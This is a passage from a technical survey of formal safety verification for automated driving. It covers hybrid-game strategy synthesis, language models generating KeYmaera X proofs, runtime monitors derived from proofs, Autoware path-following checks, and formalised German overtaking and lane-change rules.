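Kabra and colleagues' method attaches a formula to each step of a game, describing states from which the ego car can still win the rest. The ego car may take any action that makes the next step's formula true. The most permissive formula for each step is easy to write in dGL as ⟨rest of the game⟩goal, and they prove that no correct set of formulas permits more. But a car can't use these formulas, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a dGL formula is true in a given state. The software therefore looks for formulas made only of polynomial inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not",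 which a computer can check quickly by inserting the current positions and speeds.

In the stop-line example, the software starts from the goal, x ≤ s, and needs a guess for the loop. To get one, it replaces the loop with a simpler game in which the car picks one action and keeps it for ever. Braking for ever is safe if x + v²/(2B) ≤ s, so that condition becomes the guess. The software then works backwards through one round of the loop. If the car accelerates, the guess still holds after every possible duration up to ε exactly when E holds, so E is the condition for accelerating. If the car brakes, the guess still holds as long as it held before, so the guess is the condition for braking.

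Finally, the software checks that the guess implies the goal and always permits at least one action. If the guess fails, the software tries another. For a train that has to stop before a given point, the whole calculation took 12 seconds.

In the car-following game, the software also replaces the lead driver's free choice with an extreme one. It took 91 seconds to find the condition given earlier, that the follower is behind the lead car and no faster. The condition is this strict only because braking cars in the model can roll backwards. Preventing cars from rolling backwards would bring back the squared speeds of the safe-distance condition and make the arithmetic harder.

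Overtaking also has to end, so from every permitted state the formulas must leave a finite way to finish using only permitted actions. Otherwise the ego car could get stuck in the oncoming lane because its own rules forbid the way back. Kabra and colleagues include this requirement in their definition. They also describe how to test whether the result is as permissive as possible, by solving the game from the opponent's side too. If the two sets of winning states together cover every state, neither can be enlarged.

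They compared their software with *CESAR* and with NYCS, an older tool for hybrid games that needs a number for every parameter.

| Problems | Kabra and colleagues | *CESAR* | NYCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 new problems, including car following | all, in 21 to 233 s | none | none |
| 8 problems from the *CESAR* tests | all, in 12 to 311 s | all, in 15 to 312 s | none |
| 25 quadcopter flights past obstacles, with fixed numbers | 17 | none | all |

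The eight failures were timeouts after 20 minutes. The software solved flights with a single obstacle in a couple of seconds, but it failed on two flights with only two obstacles and solved one with five. Difficulty depends mostly on whether the obstacles interact, for example by leaving a pocket from which the aircraft can neither climb over one obstacle nor stay clear of the floor. A lane change between several cars has the same kind of geometry, with moving obstacles.

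### The cost of real arithmetic

Nobody seems to have computed an envelope for a lane change this way. The car-following game has 10 variables and parameters, while the two-car program has 16 and an either-or safety condition.

The number of variables matters because each backward step relies on *quantifier elimination*, which turns a formula containing "for all" or "there is" into an equivalent one without them. For example, "there is a real x with x² + px + q = 0" becomes p² ≥ 4q. In the stop-line calculation, it removes the words "for every duration up to ε". Its worst-case running time is doubly exponential. If that time grows like 2^(2^n) for n variables, each additional variable squares it.

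*Verification of Hierarchical Artifact Systems* (2016) gives a finer bound for the best known algorithm, whose running time is only singly exponential in the number of variables but doubly exponential in the number of switches between "for all" and "there is". Traffic games have many such switches: for every acceleration the lead driver picks, there is one for the ego car such that, for every duration, the cars stay apart. Each further round would add more switches. A loop invariant reduces the problem to a single round, so it also keeps the arithmetic manageable.

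Engineers can reduce the computation by replacing parameters with numbers, but the result then holds only for cars with that braking power and reaction time. They can also treat the cars in pairs, as Loos and colleagues did for a queue, or guide the arithmetic by hand. The three case studies that KeYmaera X proved only with scripts had the hardest arithmetic, and the slowest of these proofs took 31 seconds to check.

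Verified algorithms for this arithmetic are recent. According to *A Verified Decision Procedure for Univariate Real Arithmetic with the BKR Algorithm* (2021), nobody had fully verified the standard procedure for several variables in a proof assistant. *A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL* (2022) presented a verified method for the general problem. Mitsch and colleagues report that a verified replacement for KeYmaera X's external arithmetic software is still under development.

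### Language models that write proofs

The 2025 software guesses invariants with fixed rules, which somebody has to extend for each new kind of problem. In 2026 Kabra and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5, to guess the invariants instead. The model first writes an analysis of the game, setting out which player controls what. It then proposes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs. If the proof fails, the model summarises what went wrong and tries again.

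The system proved all five test problems, none of which KeYmaera X's own automation can solve. When the model saw only the list of its earlier attempts, without the summaries, it proved two. Each problem got two batches of four parallel runs, with a budget of 12 dollars per batch. Nine of the ten batches found a proof, in 17 to 47 minutes, and the tenth used up its budget in 93 minutes without finding one. One of the proofs, about a power-plant coolant system, had taken a human expert three days.

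In the predator-and-prey problem, the model has to find a strategy for a forest department that can release animals at intervals it can't predict and must keep both populations above a minimum forever. The winning strategy is to bring both populations to the level at which births and deaths balance, where they stay however long the interval lasts. The model's 49-line script contains this strategy, an invariant and a rarely used rule for differential equations. It also contains several steps that prove 1 = 1, which look pointless but work around a bug in KeYmaera X.

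Kabra and colleagues also had the system find the strategy and the starting conditions, given a sentence or two on the kind of strategy they wanted. The software calculates the easy formulas and gets the hard ones from the model. If a check fails, the model either attempts a harder proof or revises an earlier guess. The system solved four of the five problems for $0.70 to $5.50 each. The fifth, the coolant problem, used up its $10 budget. The 2025 software solved none of the five.

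Other researchers divide the work in the same way for *barrier certificates*, functions that separate safe states from unsafe ones so that no motion can cross from one side to the other. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, trained a language model to propose them. Once the model has proposed a candidate, only a much easier feasibility test remains, and the method was several orders of magnitude faster than numerical search. *BarrierBench* (2025) collects 100 test systems for such methods, 68 of which need a controller as well as a certificate.

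The two-car program's motion has a simple exact solution, which would make it easier in that respect than most of the five problems in the 2026 study, but it has more cases. A more immediate use for such software is repairing old proofs. After the latest changes to its command-line interface, KeYmaera X proved 56 of 141 continuous systems from hints, down from 96, although the theorems themselves were unaffected.

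### Wrong proofs and wrong models

A faulty proof script from a language model does not endanger the theorem, because KeYmaera X's core checks every step, as it does for any other tactic. Bad guesses waste only time and money. However, a system that tries hundreds of scripts is more likely than a person to trigger a fault in the core or the arithmetic software.

The checks don't test whether a strategy is what the user intended. In one experiment, Kabra and colleagues removed the planning stage from the synthesis system, which then produced verified strategies for three problems, but one was not the kind requested.

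A wrong model is worse, because it can make the proof easier. In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) had language models translate 20 physics problems from English into dGL. Counting the best of five attempts, GPT-4o succeeded on 20 per cent of the problems, GPT-4.1 on 45 per cent and o3 on 70 per cent. No language model solved the remaining six problems, though the best attempts may have been right but too complex for the checking software.

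The worked example asks for the average speed of a point that covers half its distance at one speed and then spends equal times at two others. In a first version of the model, the player could run every phase for zero seconds. The point then never moved, so the formula was true for any average speed. Changing one assignment into a test fixed this. The corrected model still disagreed with the textbook answer, which relies on the unstated assumptions that the distance isn't zero and the speeds are positive.

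The software caught both problems because Kabra and colleagues had supplied the right answer in advance. Nobody has such an answer for a lane change. If a language model wrote a program that left the overtaken driver without a legal move, as the faulty two-car program did, a second language model could prove it safe within minutes, and KeYmaera X would rightly accept the proof. Kabra and colleagues point out that physical models, unlike pure mathematics, can be checked by comparing their predictions with measurements from test runs.

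## Checking manoeuvres while the car is driving

A safety theorem about a model applies to a real car only while the car behaves as the model describes. Engineers can check this during the drive by comparing each new set of measurements with the model. ModelPlex, the method used for the highway network's monitor, derives this comparison from the model in the proof.

### From a proof to a monitor

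A monitor has to detect a problem before two cars touch, so checking only the safety condition itself is not enough. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that ordinary software can stop and recover from an error, whereas a car cannot undo what it has done. Their monitor checks whether the program that was proved safe could have produced the latest step. The proof covers every state the program can reach, so if the program can get from the old measurements to the new ones, the new state is safe too.

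In dL this is a diamond formula. Write x⁺ for the new value of x. The monitor asks whether ⟨one round of the program⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ …) is true. For the car at the stop line, working through the program turns this into plain arithmetic:

(E **and** a⁺ = A) **or** a⁺ = −B,

v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺ **and** x⁺ = x + vt⁺ + a⁺(t⁺)²/2, with v, v⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

KeYmaera X does this conversion once, before the drive, and proves it correct, so the car's computer only has to insert numbers. Another tool, VeriPhy, compiles such a monitor into machine code and proves that the compilation preserves the monitor's meaning.

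The first line checks the controller's decision, and the second checks whether the actual motion fits the physical model. If a decision fails its check, the car can replace it before it reaches the brakes, and Mitsch and Platzer prove that the invariant then still holds. The car can detect a departure from the physical model only after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer's theorem for that case covers a fallback that takes over at the start of the faulty step, which has already passed by the time a real car detects the fault.

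Suppose the car starts to brake from 20 metres per second exactly 40 metres before the line, but a wet road allows a deceleration of only 4 metres per second squared instead of 5. Half a second later it is travelling at 18 metres per second instead of the predicted 17.5, and the monitor raises an alarm. By then the car needs 40.5 metres to stop but has only 30.5 left. To prevent this, the designer would have had to prove the model safe with the weaker braking.

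### Measurements with errors

Real measurements never satisfy an equation exactly, so the monitor needs tolerances. For the brakes and engine, Mitsch and Platzer let the true acceleration differ from the commanded one by a limited amount, and the monitor checks whether some acceleration in that range could have produced the new speed.

Sensor error is harder to handle because the true value is never visible. If a sensor is accurate to within Δ, two readings of a constant speed can differ by 2Δ without contradicting the model. But a monitor that only compares each reading with the last one can miss a slow drift. After ten steps, it limits the drift only to 22Δ. Carrying the whole history forward as an interval fixes this.

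If the speed is constant in the model and the sensor is accurate to within 0.1, a reading of 0.45 puts the true speed between 0.35 and 0.55. A second reading of 0.60 narrows this to between 0.50 and 0.55. The simpler monitor accepts a third reading of 0.68 because it is close to the second. The better monitor raises an alarm because the third reading requires a true speed of at least 0.58, which the first two readings rule out.

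The controller also has to choose actions that are safe for every value consistent with the sensor reading. When the car is braking for the stop line, an uncertainty of 0.5 metres per second in its speed adds 2 metres to the 40 it needs to stop.

### Monitoring Autoware's path follower

Few researchers have compared a dL model with the software of a complete driving system. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Daisuke Ishii does this for the part of Autoware that follows a planned path. The path is a list of *waypoints*, each with a position and a target speed. About every 0.03 seconds, the controller picks a waypoint ahead and sets the steering and acceleration.

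Ishii adapted a model that Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) had built in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*. The car stays at the origin and the waypoint moves towards it:

```
( k := *; ?Feas;
  a := *; ?Go;
  t := 0;
  { x′ = v(ky − 1), y′ = −vkx, v′ = a, t′ = 1
    & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0 } )*
```

The waypoint is x metres ahead and y metres to the left, and k is the curvature of the car's path, which is one divided by the turning radius. Feas accepts a curvature if the waypoint lies close enough to the resulting arc:

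|k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε.

For a waypoint 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, the exact arc has a radius of 50.5 metres. With a tolerance ε of 20 centimetres, any radius from about 42 to 63 metres passes. Go requires an acceleration between −B and A that lets the car reach the target speed range before the waypoint.

Ishii proved two theorems in KeYmaera X. The safety theorem shows that the car stays in a curved corridor around the arc, and that its speed is in the target range whenever it is within ε of the waypoint. The liveness theorem shows that a moving car with the waypoint still ahead can always reach it at the right speed by some sequence of accelerations. In the liveness proof, the car accelerates if it is too slow, brakes if it is too fast, and then holds its speed.

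Ishii wrote the monitor by hand, although ModelPlex could have generated it. He modified Autoware to record the chosen waypoint and the car's state alongside the steering and acceleration commands. After each run, a script cuts the recording into windows. A window starts at every fiftieth step and ends when the car reaches the waypoint it was aiming for at the start of that window. The script tests the theorem's starting conditions at the beginning of each window, and Feas and Go at every step.

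Ishii ran 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, using a simple simulator and AWSIM, a more detailed one with a physics engine. The simple simulator produced between 2,651 and 2,817 windows, and AWSIM produced about 2,000. In the table, "arrived" means that the car came within ε of the waypoint at a speed within the second tolerance.

| Simulator | Tolerances | Starting conditions failed | No alarm, arrived | Alarm, arrived anyway | Alarm, did not arrive |
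|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.2 m, 0.8 m/s | 9.4% | 83.9% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| AWSIM | 0.2 m, 0.8 m/s | 11.2% | 77.3% | 1.2% | 10.3% |
| Simple | 0.05 m, 0.8 m/s | 9.5% | 63.9% | 6.6% | 20.1% |
| AWSIM | 0.05 m, 0.8 m/s | 12.7% | 43.7% | 3.8% | 39.8% |
| Simple | 0.2 m, 3.2 m/s | 9.4% | 84.6% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| AWSIM | 0.2 m, 3.2 m/s | 11.1% | 77.7% | 6.4% | 4.8% |

At the best settings, the monitor raised an alarm in 6.8 per cent of windows in the simple simulator and 11.5 per cent in AWSIM. Most of these alarms were justified. Tightening the position tolerance causes more alarms because the car strays from the narrower corridor, and tightening the speed tolerance makes Go fail more often. Very loose tolerances also make Go fail, so false alarms increase even though the car misses fewer waypoints. Some alarms come from brief acceleration commands of up to 2.5 metres per second squared,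 above the model's limit of 1.5. Ishii concludes that Autoware follows its path to within 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 metres per second.

The car never missed its waypoint without an alarm in any window, at any setting. The theorems alone do not guarantee this, because the liveness theorem proves only that good accelerations exist. A car that stopped short of the waypoint could still pass every check. The analysis also excluded windows that ended before the car reached the waypoint.

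The alarm rates come from simulators and cover only one of Autoware's two steering controllers. The script ran after the drive, although Ishii considers it light enough to run on board. Some routes failed for reasons he could not determine. In the earlier study, Bohrer and colleagues ran a generated monitor during simulated drives. It detected more deviations in the physics than in the controller's decisions, because the model's physics was simpler than the simulator's.

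Neither model contains another car, so neither proof rules out a collision. For a lane change, the result shows that the car stays in the lanes it has reserved, which Olderog and colleagues had to assume. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 75 centimetres to spare on each side, so an error of 40 centimetres leaves 35.

### German overtaking law in three formulas

The Munich approach checks the manoeuvre that the controller produces rather than the controller itself. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) starts from the German traffic code. The code's section on overtaking requires a driver who pulls out not to endanger anyone behind, to return to the right lane as soon as possible, and not to obstruct the overtaken driver.

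They divided an overtake at four moments. The car touches the lane marking at t₁, is wholly in the left lane at t₂, touches the marking again at t₃ and is back in its lane at t₄. With G for "at every moment", the rules become

G(pulling out → safe distance to the car behind),

G(starting to return ↔ enough room to return),

G(returning → safe distance to the car behind).

Pulling out lasts from t₁ to t₂ and returning from t₃ to t₄, while "starting to return" is true only at t₃. The legal sources require that the driver behind be able to stop if the car ahead makes an unexpected emergency stop, allowing for reaction time, but they give no figure for a safe distance. Rizaldi and colleagues turned this requirement into a test and proved in Isabelle that it accepts a distance exactly when the two cars would not collide.

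That test also covers the case where the RSS formula failed, in which the car behind brakes harder than the one ahead. For the automated car at 30 metres per second behind the lorry at 20, it requires a gap of 16.7 metres instead of the formula's 16.25. Isabelle generated the checking program from the verified definitions, including the part that works out which lane a car occupies.

Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, uses Isabelle because it has better libraries for the geometry of lane boundaries and the road that cars occupy. Defining "overtaking" requires this geometry, whereas a safe distance can be written as a formula in dL. The thesis also makes the checkers safe against rounding errors, which the 2017 example ignored.

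Rizaldi and colleagues designed the checker for data from a car's black box, but tested it on one simulated overtake from an existing planner. The ego car and a car 25 metres behind it in the left lane started at 16.7 metres per second. The lead car started 19 metres ahead of the ego car at 11.1 metres per second. The manoeuvre satisfied the first and third rules but broke the second, because the ego car returned too late. Assuming it held its initial speed, it had enough room to return after about 4.5 seconds, but it did not start to return until 7.3 seconds.

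The second formula is probably too strict. There is normally still room to return after t₃, but "starting to return" is true only for an instant, so even a prompt driver would break the rule a moment later. Rizaldi and colleagues note that a logic with time limits could relax it. The planner's run does satisfy a weaker version, in which the car returns only when there is room.

### Is there room for this lane change?

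Pek, Zahn and Althoff (2017), in *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles*, apply the same distance formulas to a lane change before the car carries it out. They take their rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. In each lane that the ego car occupies, it must stay inside a *safe free space*,

x_f + D_f < x_e < x_l − D_l,

where f is the following car, l the car ahead, D_f the distance the follower needs behind the ego car and D_l the distance the ego car needs behind the car ahead. The planned lane change passes if this holds at every moment.

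The other cars' future movements are unknown, so the check is based on the worst case. The safe distance already allows for hard braking by a car ahead. A car behind is taken to accelerate as hard as its engine allows, up to a maximum speed, until the lane change is complete, because no rule sets when its driver must react.

This assumption requires a long gap between the cars. Suppose the ego car and the follower in the new lane are both travelling at 12 metres per second, and the lane change takes 4 seconds. Under the study's limits, the follower can reach 16.67 metres per second in that time and gain 14.8 metres on the ego car. If its driver takes a second to react, it then needs a gap of 25.0 metres to stop safely. The starting gap must therefore be 39.8 metres, compared with 12 metres if the follower held its speed.

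Pek and colleagues tested the method on 556 lane changes by human drivers, recorded on US Highway 101. With a reaction time of one second, about 40 per cent were safe. The share rose to 55 per cent with 0.3 seconds, which they assumed for automated cars, and to 57 per cent with no delay. The main causes of failure were too little distance to the car behind and gaps that full acceleration would have closed.

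In simulations of emergency braking, every lane change judged safe avoided a collision, and all the others ended in one. The rejections are therefore correct under the worst-case assumptions. But the recorded drivers completed all of these lane changes, and an automated car using this check would have refused 45 per cent of them. The designer can assume that the following car accelerates more gently, which would allow more lane changes but weaken the guarantee.

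They also let the ego car follow more closely before a lane change if it could swerve into a free neighbouring lane instead of braking. They calculate the time for the swerve from the sideways acceleration alone, leaving out the time the car needs to straighten up. Moving 3.5 metres sideways at 6.86 metres per second squared takes one second, at which point the car is still moving sideways at 6.9 metres per second.

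### Drivers who break the rules

The check assumes that the cars ahead and behind stay in their lanes. To find out what happens when they don't, Pek and colleagues generated 100 million random lane changes, of which about 60 million passed. They then made one of the other drivers misbehave, and about 20 million became unsafe. In 74 per cent of these, a car from a third lane had moved into the gap. In 25 per cent the follower had accelerated too hard, and in the rest a neighbouring car had changed lanes just after the ego car.

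When the ego car detects the misbehaviour, it re-plans by braking, accelerating or returning to its old lane. In simulation, it avoided a collision every time and had to make an emergency stop in 0.1 per cent of cases. These results are not a proof, and they depend on knowing the other cars' positions.

If the car ahead keeps braking while the car behind keeps accelerating, a collision may be unavoidable. The ego car could soften the impact by choosing a speed halfway between the two, but it would close in on the car ahead and might be to blame for hitting it. If it keeps its distance from the car ahead, the driver behind is at fault, though the passengers may be worse off. Pek and colleagues want legislators to decide which option the car may take.

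### A few seconds at a time

A dL theorem holds for drives of any length, but one faulty assumption about the car or the traffic can make it inapplicable. A manoeuvre check uses the positions and speeds that the car has just measured, and it can test plans from any source, including a neural network. Each check covers only the plan it tests, and only if the other cars stay within their assumed limits.

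A car can still get a lasting safety guarantee from repeated short checks. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), designed for roads where parked cars or buildings hide other traffic, starts with a safe plan. It adopts a more ambitious one only if, after the next step, a safe fallback would exist against everything the other road users could do. Otherwise it carries out the fallback from the previous step. By induction a safe plan always exists, just as a loop invariant holds after any number of rounds. The argument requires that the *reachable sets* include every place the other road users could get to. The planner shrinks these sets by assuming that the others obey traffic rules, which makes it less cautious, but the guarantee then doesn't cover road users who break the rules.

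*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses such sets to check a language model's driving decisions. The model ranks pairs of actions, such as braking and moving to the left lane. The software turns each pair into a logical formula, adds the formalised German traffic rules, and computes which states the ego car can reach while satisfying the formula and the rules and avoiding other road users. If the set becomes empty within the planning period, the software rejects the pair and tries the next. If none passes, the car follows a fail-safe plan.

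If the computed set is empty, the action is impossible. A non-empty set suggests that the action is possible but does not prove it, because the computed set is slightly larger than the true one and a planner still has to find a drivable path inside it. Lin and colleagues also caution that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the predictions about other traffic.

In *MakSafe*, Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026) keep checks fast by predicting only one future for each surrounding car, at constant acceleration, while still considering the ego car's possible choices. In their example, the ego car approaches a fork at 5 metres per second. The left branch passes the check because the car there is travelling at the same speed. The right branch fails because the car there is travelling at 2 metres per second, so the ego car would hit it in about 1.8 seconds, and the rule requires more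 than 2 seconds. Each check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, but the forecast does not account for a car that brakes suddenly. They have not yet produced a machine-checked proof that the program computes what its definitions require.

All these checks depend on a correct translation of the law, and researchers are still adding rules. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalises the German no-overtaking sign as a duty to stay in the rightmost lane. Because duties change with the situation and the country, *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes using language models to derive the requirements from legal texts. The models' output would need the same scrutiny as the formula for returning "as soon as possible". Legal experts helped to write that formula, but a driver who returns promptly would probably still break it.
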